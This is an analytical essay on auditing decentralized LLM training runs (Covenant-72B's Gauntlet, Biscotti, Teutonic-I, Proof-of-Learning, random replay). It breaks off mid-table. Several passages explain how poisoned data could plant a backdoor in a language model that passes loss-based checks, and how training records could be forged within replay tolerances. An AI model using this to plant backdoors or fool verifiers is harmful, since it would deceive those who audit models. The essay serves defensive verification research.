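At the start of a round, every peer holds the same weights. Each peer then takes 30 optimizer steps alone, which lasts 20 minutes and uses about 11.8 million tokens at the standard settings.At 32 bits per number, the resulting pseudo-gradient would take up 288 gigabytes, so the peer compresses it. It divides the list into chunks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each chunk and rounds them to 2 bits. Recording the position of each number takes another 12 bits. A chunk therefore shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, and the whole update to about 2 gigabytes. The peer saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next pseudo-gradient:

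sent = compress(0.95 *e* + Δ),  new *e* = 0.95 *e* + Δ − sent

where Δ is the new pseudo-gradient and *e* the leftover from earlier rounds. If a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.2 in every round but too small to make the selection, the total grows from 0.2 to 0.39 and then 0.57, until the peer sends it. This makes auditing harder. Someone who repeats the 30 steps can't reproduce the update without also knowing the peer's leftovers from earlier rounds.

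The peer uploads the compressed update to its own online storage at Cloudflare. The validator scores some of the updates and publishes a list of at most 20 contributors. All peers download these contributors' updates, average them and apply the result, so their copies of the model match again. The exchange took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

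### How Gauntlet scores a peer

The scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with 1.2 billion parameters that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Its main test applies a peer's update to a copy of the model and measures how far the loss falls:

loss score = *L*(*θ*, *D*) − *L*(*θ* − *β*Δ, *D*)

Here *θ* stands for the shared weights, Δ for the peer's update, *D* for a small random sample of text and *β* for a small step size. If the loss starts at 2.500, an update that lowers it to 2.498 scores 0.002, and one that raises it to 2.503 scores −0.003.

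These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer that works the same way throughout, and the validator has time to test only some of the peers in each round. But the ranking within a round is fairly reliable. Gauntlet therefore uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to give each peer a lasting rating, which it updates based on how the peer ranks against the others tested in the same round.

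A good loss score doesn't prove that a peer did any work. Peers can read each other's uploads, so a lazy one could copy a good update and submit it as its own. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the data and computes the loss score twice, once on that portion and once on random text. It keeps a running average of which score is higher:

*μ* ← *γμ* + (1 − *γ*) × sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)

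The sign is +1 or −1, and *γ* determines how slowly the average changes. An honest peer usually improves the model most on the text it trained on. If this happens in 80 percent of its tests, *μ* settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update is about equally likely to do better on either sample, so the copier's *μ* stays near zero. In Covenant-72B, the assigned portions could overlap, which helps a copier whose data overlaps with its victim's. The test also can't show that a peer used only its assigned data. Lidin and colleagues wanted peers to be free to process extra data, because this could improve the model.

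Gauntlet runs simpler checks on many more peers. It checks that an update arrived within the time window, has the right format, and comes from a peer whose model is up to date. For the last of these in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each peer sent two numbers from every block of its weights, and the validator computed

sync score = average of |validator's weight − peer's weight| / *α*

where *α* is the step size. In that run, every update moved each weight up or down by exactly *α*, so the score gave a rough count of how many steps a peer was behind. A peer failed if its score was above 3. Each failed check multiplied *μ* by 0.75, so five failures in a row left less than a quarter of it. Covenant-72B also checked for liveness and synchronization, although its weights no longer moved in equal steps.

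A peer's final score is *μ* times its rating. To set the payments, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest peer's score from everyone's and squares the results. Squaring discourages people from dividing their machines among several identities. Suppose someone could run either one peer that scores 4 above the lowest or four peers that each score 1 above it. Without squaring, both options would earn the same, but with squaring the single peer earns 16 shares and the four together earn 4. Squaring doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to lose money.

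As a further safeguard, Covenant-72B scales the updates relative to their median length when it averages them. Suppose 19 honest peers each send +1 for a model with a single weight, and one attacker wants the average to be −1. By the formula *v* = *nU* − *S*, the attacker must send −39. Scaling shortens this to −1, so the average is 0.9. But scaling does not change an update's direction, so it does not stop a small, consistent bias.

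### Untested against deliberate attackers

Lidin and colleagues tested the rating with three simulated peers. One worked normally, one processed twice as much data, and one had fallen three rounds behind. The rating soon separated them, but none of the three was trying to damage the model or mislead the validator. The team also reports that equalizing the lengths of updates greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers in practice, but gives no measurements. The main text of *Covenant-72B* describes no experiments with attackers either.

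Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss an attack, and that one harmful update may enter the model before the sender's rating falls. In their run, the model used updates from 15 peers per round but the validators tested five, so at least ten updates entered the average without a loss test in that round. An attacker could work honestly until it had a high rating and then send a harmful update. If the validator tested five of 25 peers at random, that update would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding the test. A bad score in a later round would lower the attacker's rating but would not undo the damage.

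Gauntlet also penalizes offenders less severely than the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, which bans them. A poor loss score may result from an attack, a software fault or an unlucky batch, so Gauntlet only reduces the peer's pay and eventually stops using its updates.

The finished model shows no sign of general damage. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 scored 84.3. These scores make a successful availability attack unlikely, but they don't rule out a backdoor or show whether anyone attempted an attack.

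### 24.4 active peers and 16.9 contributors

An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the model used 16.9 of them. The run accepted at most 20 contributors per round, and Covenant AI deliberately kept a few more peers active so that a spare could replace anyone who dropped out. Even if every update had been perfect, an average of at least 4.4 per round would have gone unused, so the difference of 7.5 is not the number of attacks Gauntlet stopped.

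That leaves at most 3.1 per round that the cap doesn't explain. *Covenant-72B* mentions failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for leaving out an update, but gives no figure for any of them. These totals don't distinguish a late upload over a slow connection from an attempt to sabotage the model. An attack that passed the checks would be counted among the 16.9.

The figure of 70 participants counts registration numbers on the blockchain. *Covenant-72B* calls it a lower bound because a number can pass from one owner to another, but one person can also register several times, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

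### What the blockchain holds

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that hosts many separate projects, called subnets, and pays their participants in tokens. Only a small part of the training process takes place on the blockchain:

| Place or party | What it holds or decides |
|---|---|
| Bittensor blockchain | Registrations, the keys for reading peers' storage, scores and payments |
| Validator | Which updates to test, how they score, and which ones the model uses |
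| Cloudflare storage | The updates themselves |
| Covenant AI | The model's design, the training data and the planned learning rate |

To check a published score, someone has to download the update and repeat the loss test while the file is still available. Lidin and colleagues describe posting storage keys and scores on the blockchain, but not hashes of the updates. Without hashes, a peer could later replace a harmful file with a harmless one, and the blockchain would not show the change. Everyone also depends on Cloudflare to deliver the files and record when they arrived.

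Bittensor can combine scores from several validators. Each must deposit tokens, called its stake, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the system Lidin and colleagues describe, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of contributors and the checkpoints that newcomers load. The team chose this for simplicity and suggests decentralizing both tasks later. Peers could ignore the list, but their models would then drift from the validator's, and they would lose their pay. The validator therefore acts as a central authority over the model, although anyone may join and the payments are public.

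The run still needed someone in charge, and Covenant AI made two sensible corrections during training. When fewer peers than expected took part, it kept the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to lengthen the schedule. It also reduced the effect of each round's average by about a third when the loss stopped improving late in training.

### Biscotti: the model on the ledger

*Biscotti* (2018), by Shayan, Fung and colleagues, describes a much earlier design that puts the model itself on the ledger and uses committees instead of a validator. It is meant for participants who want to keep their data private. Every training step adds a block containing the current weights, the sum of the updates, a commitment to each update, and the signatures of the peers that checked it.

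In Biscotti, a lottery based on the previous block's hash chooses one committee to check the updates and another to add them up. A peer's chance of selection depends on its stake, which is a reputation it earns by contributing. Each member of the checking committee runs Multi-Krum, and an update counts only if a majority of them sign it.

Updates can reveal private data, so the checkers see them only with random noise added. An attacker who chose their own noise could make a poisoned update look honest, and the noise would be removed before the updates were added up. Biscotti prevents this by taking the noise from other peers, who must commit to it before training begins.

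The second committee adds up the updates without the noise. Each member receives only pieces of an update, and about half the committee would have to cooperate to reconstruct it. Anyone can check the total because the product of the commitments equals the commitment to the sum. As a simplified example, let the commitment to *x* be 2^*x*. Updates of 3 and 5 have commitments of 8 and 32, and 8 × 32 = 256 = 2⁸, which is the commitment to 3 + 5. Biscotti uses a version based on elliptic curves, so nobody can easily work out *x* from its commitment.

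No single party in Biscotti chooses the updates, but the committees have to be large. Shayan and colleagues calculate that if an attacker holds 30 percent of the stake, a committee needs 26 members to keep the attacker's chance of a majority below 1 percent. Their experiments used three members by default, which by the same formula gives the attacker a majority about 22 percent of the time. A trusted party also has to distribute the first block, which lists the participants and their initial stakes. The team excluded backdoors and attackers who adapt to Multi-Krum.

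Storage is a more basic obstacle for large models. The biggest model in Biscotti's experiments had 7,850 parameters, or about 31 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Covenant-72B's weights would add 144 gigabytes to the ledger every round, even at 16 bits each. Biscotti was also slow with small models. Training a classifier of handwritten digits with 200 peers took about four and a half hours, 14 times as long as with a central server.

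### Teutonic-I: duels between checkpoints

The project that later took over Covenant AI's subnet tests complete models instead of updates. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the model, participants competed from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Each took the current best model, called the king, and trained it further with any data, method and hardware. To replace the king, the new model had to predict text better than the king did in a direct comparison, called a duel.

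Both models read the same sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the evaluator calculated for each sequence

*d* = king's loss − challenger's loss

An average above zero could be luck, so the evaluator used a statistical method called the bootstrap. It drew a new set of the same size from the *d* values at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the average. It did this 10,000 times, then set a lower bound so that only about ten of the averages fell below it. The challenger won if this bound was above 0.0015. Suppose the averages have a standard deviation of 0.0005. A challenger with an average improvement of 0.0040 has a lower bound of about 0.0025 and wins. One with an average improvement of 0.0025 has a bound of about 0.0010 and loses, even though it is probably the better model.

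The hash of the block in which a challenger was submitted determined the test text, so participants couldn't memorize it in advance. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 won. If every challenger had improved the loss by exactly 0.0015, only about two would have won by chance, so nearly all the accepted models were probably real improvements on the tested text. The best accepted model, with 8.6 billion parameters, scored 75.3 percent on MMLU, eight points more than the much larger Covenant-72B.

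This method protects the model from general damage better than Gauntlet does, because a checkpoint must win a duel before it becomes the shared model, and a broken one loses. But the winner supplies every weight of the new king, while each Covenant-72B peer contributed only one of up to 20 averaged updates.

An attacker who trains the king well enough to win a duel can therefore also plant a backdoor with almost no increase in loss. Suppose one sequence in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on that sequence by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which is 1/300 of the improvement needed to win. The test would probably not include the trigger at all. It uses 10,000 sequences, according to *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* on the trade site TAO Daily, so the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 1 percent.

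Later winners start from the infected model and may pass the backdoor on without knowing it. The source would also be hard to find, because participants chose their own data. dendriteholdings gives neither names nor filtering methods even for the 12 datasets the competition used in its tests.

Gauntlet has the same weakness, since its loss score is also an average over ordinary text. A peer could add poisoned documents to its assigned training data and still score well. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that implanted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models would be less than 4 percent of the text a Covenant-72B peer trains on in one round. Compression and averaging with other peers' updates might weaken such a backdoor, but neither paper on Gauntlet reports testing this.

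### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, about a month after presenting the finished model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes a statement by its founder, Sam Dare, who accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no single owner. Dare and Steeves had both worked on the Gauntlet paper. Dare alleged that Steeves had:

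- stopped the token payments to Covenant AI's subnets
- taken away the team's ability to moderate its own discussion channels
- withdrawn support for the subnets' infrastructure
- put pressure on the company through large, well-timed token sales.

Steeves rejected the accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he had no power to stop payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because, by his account, the subnets weren't running, and the sales amounted to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.

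The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Each subnet has its own token, and Steeves acknowledged that buying and selling these tokens changes how much the network pays the subnet. Any large holder can therefore reduce a project's income by selling, without special powers. Whether Steeves's sales were large enough to matter is disputed. The announcement also affected participants, since the price of Bittensor's main token fell 15 percent within two hours.

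The Block notes that Steeves did not answer the claim that he controlled the three keys used to upgrade the network. Bittensor's *Governance* page confirms that these keys exist and belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which the Gauntlet paper lists as Steeves's affiliation. The keyholders can change the network's rules, and participants have no on-chain vote. Bittensor's developer documentation called this a "centralized model" and explained that two of the three keys were enough to make a change. Two people could therefore change how the network pays for training, though the documents don't show whether Steeves directs the other keyholders.

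A planned reform would let up to 32 large investors and subnet owners review decisions after the keyholders approve them. A decision would take effect unless at least 51 percent voted against it. According to Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, the network had not yet introduced this system, which would add no check until the reviewing groups had members.

Steeves rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic four days after Covenant AI left, according to TAO Daily. Covenant AI had already published its model and checkpoints under an open licence, so people could still use them despite the dispute. But the company no longer ran the subnet where it had recruited and paid its peers.

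The network has since let token holders take over a subnet by locking up enough of its tokens. Arbos explains in *The V431 Upgrade* (2026) that locking tokens earns a holder "conviction", a score that grows with time. Once a subnet is more than a year old and the total conviction exceeds 10 percent of its tokens, the holder with the highest score becomes the owner and receives the owner's share of the payments. An outsider who permanently locks 16 percent of the tokens would reach the threshold alone in about 43 days. The current owner can resist by locking more tokens, and the owner's tokens count immediately.

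## Proof-of-Learning: saved checkpoints as evidence of training

The blockchain behind Covenant-72B recorded who took part and what they earned, but not how the model's weights changed from round to round. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed recording the weights themselves in enough detail for an outsider to repeat parts of the training. They intended the record for two uses. If someone steals a model, its owner can present its training history, which the thief doesn't have. If a company sends part of its training to outside machines, each machine can show that it did the work correctly.

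### What the trainer saves

During training, the trainer saves:

- the weights after every *k* steps
- the list of examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples
- the settings, such as the learning rate.

The trainer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the signature with a date, for example on a ledger. A thief who copies the record later can't claim to have had it first. The ledger proves only the date, so the scheme also needs a verifier, such as a court, that everyone trusts to judge the contents honestly.

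The verifier first checks whether the initial weights are random. Without this check, a thief could present stolen weights as a random start and train them for a few more steps. Genuine random weights follow a known distribution, and a standard statistical test shows whether the recorded ones do. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a small image classifier failed the test after an average of seven training steps, and a larger one failed after a single step. If training started from an existing model instead, that model needs its own record.

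### Which intervals the verifier replays

Like the auditor in Berghoff's scheme, the verifier replays only some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each epoch (one pass through the dataset), it measures how far the weights moved in each interval and replays the *Q* intervals with the largest movements.

This rule targets records that join the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights have to jump at the join, and in the experiments the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. Those runs had 200 epochs of 390 steps each. Replaying the largest step of every epoch was certain to include the jump, while replaying 200 random steps would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including it. However, a forger can predict which intervals the verifier will choose and make sure those are genuine. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding some random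 checks.

The verifier also needs the training examples for every interval it replays. With *S* steps per epoch and *E* epochs, the share of the dataset it can expect to see is

1 − (1 − *Qk*/*S*)^*E*

Each epoch shuffles the examples differently, so replaying one step per epoch in a run of this size reveals about 40 percent of the data to the verifier. Replaying one interval of 12 steps per epoch reveals nearly all of it. A hospital using this method could keep its records from the public but not from the verifier.

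### The distance test

To replay an interval, the verifier loads the recorded weights *W*ₜ, trains for *k* steps on the recorded batches, and compares its result *W*′ₜ₊ₖ with the recorded *W*ₜ₊ₖ. The interval passes if

‖*W*′ₜ₊ₖ − *W*ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ *δ*

The tolerance *δ* is necessary because the two results normally differ slightly even when everyone is honest, mainly through rounding. Jia and colleagues measured the difference for ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. They expressed it as a share of the distance between two models trained independently on the same task:

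| What they replayed | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Single steps, each from the recorded weights | 0.1% |
| The whole run, from the same starting weights | 95.5% |
| The whole run, with deterministic settings | 56.9% |

A complete replay from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, produced a model almost as different from the original as an unrelated one. The verifier therefore has to restart from the recorded weights at every checkpoint. The tolerance must be larger than the difference an honest replay produces over one interval, and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Saving one checkpoint per epoch was frequent enough to allow such a tolerance.

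The deterministic settings available in 2021 slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and still left large differences between runs. ByteDance later replayed training on identical chips and got bit-for-bit matches with almost no overhead. A company that checks its own cluster may therefore not need a tolerance for mismatches, but an outside verifier with a different type of chip usually does.

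### A consistent record of training that never happened

Suppose a model has one weight, the tolerance is 0.05, and the recorded weight goes from 5.00 to 4.17 in one interval. The verifier's replay gives 4.21. The interval passes because the difference is only 0.04, whether that difference comes from rounding or from a trainer who altered the number. The verifier starts the next replay from the recorded 4.17, so it never adds up the differences across intervals. A trainer who shifts the weight by 0.04 in each of 100 intervals can therefore move it by up to 4 in total and pass every check, even though the declared training would not have produced the final model.

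Zhang, Liu and colleagues published the first counterexample to Proof-of-Learning in 2021, a way to forge a passing record with less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes all seven people who proposed Proof-of-Learning, responded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They accept the conclusion but dispute the experiments behind it. In those experiments the forger chose how often to save checkpoints, and one test used a tolerance of 10 percent. When Fang and colleagues made the checkpoint intervals and the tolerance ten times smaller, the forgery no longer worked.

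They then found forgeries of their own that did not depend on such favourable settings and needed hardly any computation. These passed even when the verifier replayed every interval, because the tolerance was fixed. Honest updates vary in size during training, so a tolerance wide enough for the noisiest interval can be far too generous for the others.

Fang and colleagues also looked for a way to forge a fully valid training history that ends at the stolen weights but takes less computation than the original run. They found none, even with access to the training data. Independent runs of ResNet-20 ended about 71 units apart, although each model's weight vector had a length of only about 55, so a second run is very unlikely to arrive at the same weights by chance. This suggests that training is hard to fake and that the weakness lies in the comparison. But they could not prove that such a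 forgery is impossible, and they concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

One of their remedies is a tolerance that depends on the size of the update. If *g* is the recorded change in the weights over an interval and *g*′ the change in the replay, the interval passes when

‖*g* − *g*′‖ < *α* × min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g*′‖)

With *α* = 1, this test rejected every forgery known to the team. It is still loose, because two updates of equal length can point almost 60 degrees apart and pass. A smaller *α* would be stricter, but too small an *α* would reject honest trainers. The team also wants trainers to commit to their data before anyone asks for it, so that a forger can't invent examples to fit the intervals the verifier picks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making Proof-of-Learning withstand forgery as a problem for future research.

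Forgers in an ownership dispute already have the finished model, so they can build a forgery around its final weights. A worker in a distributed run doesn't know what the final weights will be, so those forgeries don't carry over directly. The tolerance for rounding error is still a problem, because a worker can alter its result by any amount within it.

### Recovering the data from the checkpoints

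Later attempts to repair the scheme looked for other signs of honest training. One checked six statistical properties of the saved weights without replaying any training. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a forged record could match an honest one on five of the six. The sixth, the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in an honest record, but in the paper's test it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forgery.

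To avoid repairing one hole after another, Chang and colleagues defined a training record formally. It consists of a method for choosing the first weights, a sequence of training algorithms *T*ᵢ, a sequence of checkpoints *M*ᵢ and a sequence of datasets *D*ᵢ, such that

*M*ᵢ₊₁ = *M*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*ᵢ, *D*ᵢ) + *z*ᵢ

where *z*ᵢ is numerical noise that never exceeds a fixed limit. They assume that a forger knows the final model, the training data and even the random seed, but wants to spend less than honest training costs. They also assume that no cheaper way of training the model exists, and that finding data to produce a chosen update costs more than computing an update.

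These assumptions imply that honest checkpoints depend more strongly on the training data than checkpoints from a manipulated algorithm. A forger saves work by steering towards the known final weights, so the data has less influence on the path. The verifier can test this without seeing the training data. It constructs a small set of artificial examples that would push the weights along the recorded path, trains new models on them, and measures how well those models perform on real test examples. Artificial examples from an honest record should resemble the training data more closely and produce better models than those from a forged record.

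Chang and colleagues compared honest records with seven forgeries on three image classifiers and two datasets. With 500 or 1,000 artificial images, models based on the honest record were always 1.07 to 1.41 times as accurate as those based on the best forgery. With fewer images, a forgery sometimes produced more accurate models, and in the worst case the honest record's models were about half as accurate as the forgery's. The method picks the best of several competing records, which suits a dispute between two companies claiming the same model. But a training run has only one record, and the experiments give no fixed score that it would have to reach.

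### Traces of the declared data

An auditor of a training run usually wants to know what data went into the model, not who owns it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, test this using a side effect of training. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure the effect for a document *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

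*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unused documents − loss on *d*

Suppose the average loss on unused documents is 3.50 at two neighbouring checkpoints, and the loss on *d* falls from 3.49 at the first to 3.40 at the second. *M* then rises from 0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on *d* between them. One document is weak evidence, but the average of *M* over many documents peaks clearly at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them.

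Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved every 1,000 steps. They also found it in the published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The pattern was stronger in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough, and their new checks together used 1.3 percent as much computation as training.

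Invented checkpoints lack the peaks, because no model trained on the declared data in between. If a record joins two runs, the model after the join shows no trace of the documents declared before the join. The test can also estimate how much declared data a trainer skipped. The estimate uses a threshold set so that 10 percent of unused documents have a rise in *M* below it. If the trainer used all the declared data, perhaps only 1 percent of the declared documents fall below the threshold. If the trainer skipped half of them, the skipped half behaves like unused documents, and the share below the threshold becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent. Dividing this by the 10 percent for unused documents gives 55 percent, an upper limit on the share skipped. In the GPT-2 experiments, this limit separated complete training from runs that skipped as little as 5 percent of the data in an interval.

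A forger could still try to make up a dataset that fits the finished weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the random seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single letter in one document changes both completely. The verifier then checks whether the peaks follow the declared order. The trainer must fix the whole dataset before training starts, or at least fix large batches of it one after another. The method therefore doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during training.

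The memorization test cannot detect secretly added data because the verifier can measure *M* only for documents it knows about. A model that also trained on undeclared text still shows the expected signs of training on the declared text. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent computer code to a single interval, and the test detected neither addition. But the weights had moved further than normal in that interval, which gave the verifier a reason to replay it, and the replay revealed the addition.

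That second defence depends on the addition being large. Five percent of one interval was about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times the 420,000 poisoned tokens that implanted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect backdoors created by small additions of data or small edits to the weights. Replaying the interval that contains such an addition might still reveal it if it changed the weights by more than the tolerance, but the verifier would have to choose that interval by chance.

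### Storage for a run like Covenant-72B

A checkpoint of ResNet-20 takes up about a megabyte, so saving one per epoch for 200 epochs takes about 200 megabytes. *Covenant-72B* gives enough detail to estimate the size of the same record for a large open run. The estimate assumes that each peer saves its state once per round, after its 30 local steps and before the averaging. Assuming 12 bytes per parameter (4 for the weight and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages), one state of the 72.7-billion-parameter model takes up about 0.87 terabytes.

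The number of rounds is less certain. At 11.8 million tokens per peer and an average of 16.9 contributors per round, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, but *Covenant-72B* lists the final checkpoint as step 6,190. That step number must count rounds, since 6,190 local steps would cover only about 41 billion tokens.

| | 5,500 rounds | 6,190 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One peer | 4.8 petabytes | 5.4 petabytes |
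| Seventeen peers | 82 petabytes | 92 petabytes |

The compression leftovers that each peer carries from round to round would add another third to the storage if peers saved them at full precision. Jia and colleagues halved their storage by saving weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which introduced little error in their tests.

Moving the data would be as hard as storing it. At the 110 megabits per second that *Covenant-72B* assumes for uploads, sending one state takes almost 18 hours, while a round takes about 21 minutes. Each peer would therefore have to keep its own record, and if anyone can leave the run at any time, a departing peer could take the evidence with it. Publishing only a hash of each state would commit the peer to its contents, but no one could replay the training from a state that the peer had deleted.

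Saving a state every 100 rounds would reduce the total to about 54 terabytes per peer. All the contributors' compressed updates would take up only about 200 terabytes for the whole run, and anyone could use them to reconstruct the shared weights at the start of every round. But to check a particular update, the verifier might have to repeat up to 100 rounds of the peer's work to recover its optimizer state, which would take up to 33 hours on the same hardware. Small rounding differences would also build up in the optimizer's running averages, so the verifier would need a wider tolerance.

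### When many workers contribute

Proof-of-Learning describes one trainer, whose checkpoints form a single chain. With many workers, the chain splits into one branch per worker at every round and joins again when their updates are combined. In the four-worker example, the average should have been +1, but D sent −7 and turned it into −1. If the record contains only the shared weights before and after the step, a verifier who repeats the step can tell that the result is wrong, but not whether D sent −7, A did, or the server averaged four honest updates incorrectly.

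The record therefore has to attribute every update to its sender. Each worker needs to sign a statement containing the hash of its update, the hash of the weights it started from, and the batches it used. A verifier can then replay only D's part. The signature also protects D, because a server that changed D's honest +1 to −7 could not produce D's signature for the altered update.

The record must show the order of events too. A worker on a slow connection might compute a correct update from the weights of an earlier round, and a replay from the current weights would make that update look false. For Covenant-72B, the record would also need to include what compression left out of each peer's update in the previous round.

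Compression also complicates the distance test. A peer sends only the largest numbers in each chunk, so a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it selects. The verifier can avoid this problem by first checking that its own final weights match the peer's recorded final weights within a tolerance, then compressing the recorded weights itself. The result should match the signed update exactly.

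The last addition to the record is the aggregation step. For Covenant-72B, this means the list of contributors, the scaling factor for each update, and the step size, which changed late in the run. With these, anyone can download the updates for a round, about 34 gigabytes, and recompute the new shared weights without doing any training. For the result to match bit for bit, the record must also include the order in which the updates were summed.

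If the record doesn't also include rejected updates and their scores, a validator could keep rejecting an honest peer's work, and every replay of the accepted updates would still pass. To contest a rejection, the peer would need the rejected update, the shared weights and the sample of text the validator used, so that someone else could repeat the loss test.

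## Sealed training records checked by random replay

Proof-of-Learning's verifier replays the intervals in which the weights changed most, so a forger can predict which intervals will be checked and falsify the others. Several systems from 2026 instead replay randomly chosen steps, and choose them only after the trainer can no longer change the record.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer's model for 200 steps. At every step, its software records a hash of the weights before and after the step, the batch and the settings, together with the hash of the previous record. Every few steps it also saves a checkpoint. After step 200, the company seals the record by sending the auditor the final hash, which depends on all the earlier records. Someone then picks steps at random, say 35 and 112. For each, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training from there, and compares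 the results with the record.

The random numbers must be drawn after the company seals its record. A company that saw them earlier could train properly at steps 35 and 112 and skip the rest. A company that could seal many versions of its record could wait for the draw and submit a version whose false steps were not selected. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes using drand, a public service in which several organisations jointly generate random numbers. The auditor takes the first number published after it accepts the seal and combines it with the final hash. The main prototype instead drew its random numbers locally after sealing.

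### Unaltered records and true records

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record since its owner committed to it, but not that the record was true. If worker D in the four-worker example commits to its false update of −7, the −7 will still match its hash.

IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes ledgers for signed statements about products and compares registering a statement to notarizing a contract. A notary can confirm who signed the contract and when without knowing whether its contents are true.

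Replay verifies only the recorded steps that the auditor repeats. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a study of reinforcement-learning logs, Liu (2026) also points out that an exact replay verifies the log but can't establish that whoever kept it was honest. A company could keep a perfect record of one run and deliver a model from another. Xia and colleagues' ReplayAudit system therefore puts a hash of the finished weights in the last record, so the customer can check the delivered model against it.

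An accurate record can also describe harmful training. Xia and colleagues simulated a provider that trained on data from outside the agreed dataset, and random checks caught this about as often as probability theory predicts. When the harmful data was part of the agreed dataset, the checks never caught it, because every step was a correct computation on declared data.

### How many steps to check

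If *k* of a run's *N* steps are false, the first random check misses them with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. The second check has one step fewer to choose from, and so on. With *s* checks, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

*P* = 1 − (*N* − *k*)/*N* × (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* − *s* + 1)/(*N* − *s* + 1)

For a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate:

| False steps | Chance of selecting one with 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance | Penalty that makes cheating unprofitable |
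|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 | over 19 times the gain |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 | over 3.38 times the gain |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 | over 1.45 times the gain |

The penalties are calculated for ten checks and a provider that cares only about its average profit. With a 5 percent risk of detection, cheating goes undetected 19 times on average for each time it is caught, so the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain. Such a penalty may deter a provider that skips work to save money, but not an attacker who will pay to plant a backdoor.

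The auditor's chance of catching a false step is often higher than these figures, because it also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the selected step. In one calculation by Xia and colleagues, with five false steps and a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks had a 22.83 percent chance of selecting a false step directly but a 55 percent chance of replaying at least one.

In longer runs, the number of checks needed depends on whether the number of false steps also grows. If 5 percent of all steps are false, about 45 checks give a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one, even in a run of a million steps. If only ten steps in a run of 100,000 are false, the auditor needs about 20,600 checks for the same chance. A provider that skips work must do so often to save much, so random replay is much better at catching it than at catching an attacker who needs only a few false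 steps.

### Directing the checks with reported values

ReplayAudit tries to reduce the number of checks by using two values that the provider reports for every step: the change in the loss and the size of the weight update. It ranks the steps by how unusual these values are, gives about 80 percent of the checks to the most unusual 15 percent of steps, and draws the rest at random from the remaining steps. Whether a step passes depends only on its replay, so an unusual value doesn't count as evidence of cheating.

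This worked well when the provider used too high a learning rate, but badly when it skipped weight updates. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, five of them false. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate, three of the five ranked in the top 15 percent in every run, and the chance of selecting a false step with ten checks rose from 22.83 to 64.02 percent. When the false steps skipped the weight update, only one of the 15 across three runs ranked that high. In two of those runs, the chance fell to 5.15 percent.

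The team also timed complete audits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps. They chose the number of checks to give at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step:

| Kind of cheating | Random checks | Directed checks | Median time, random | Median time, directed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
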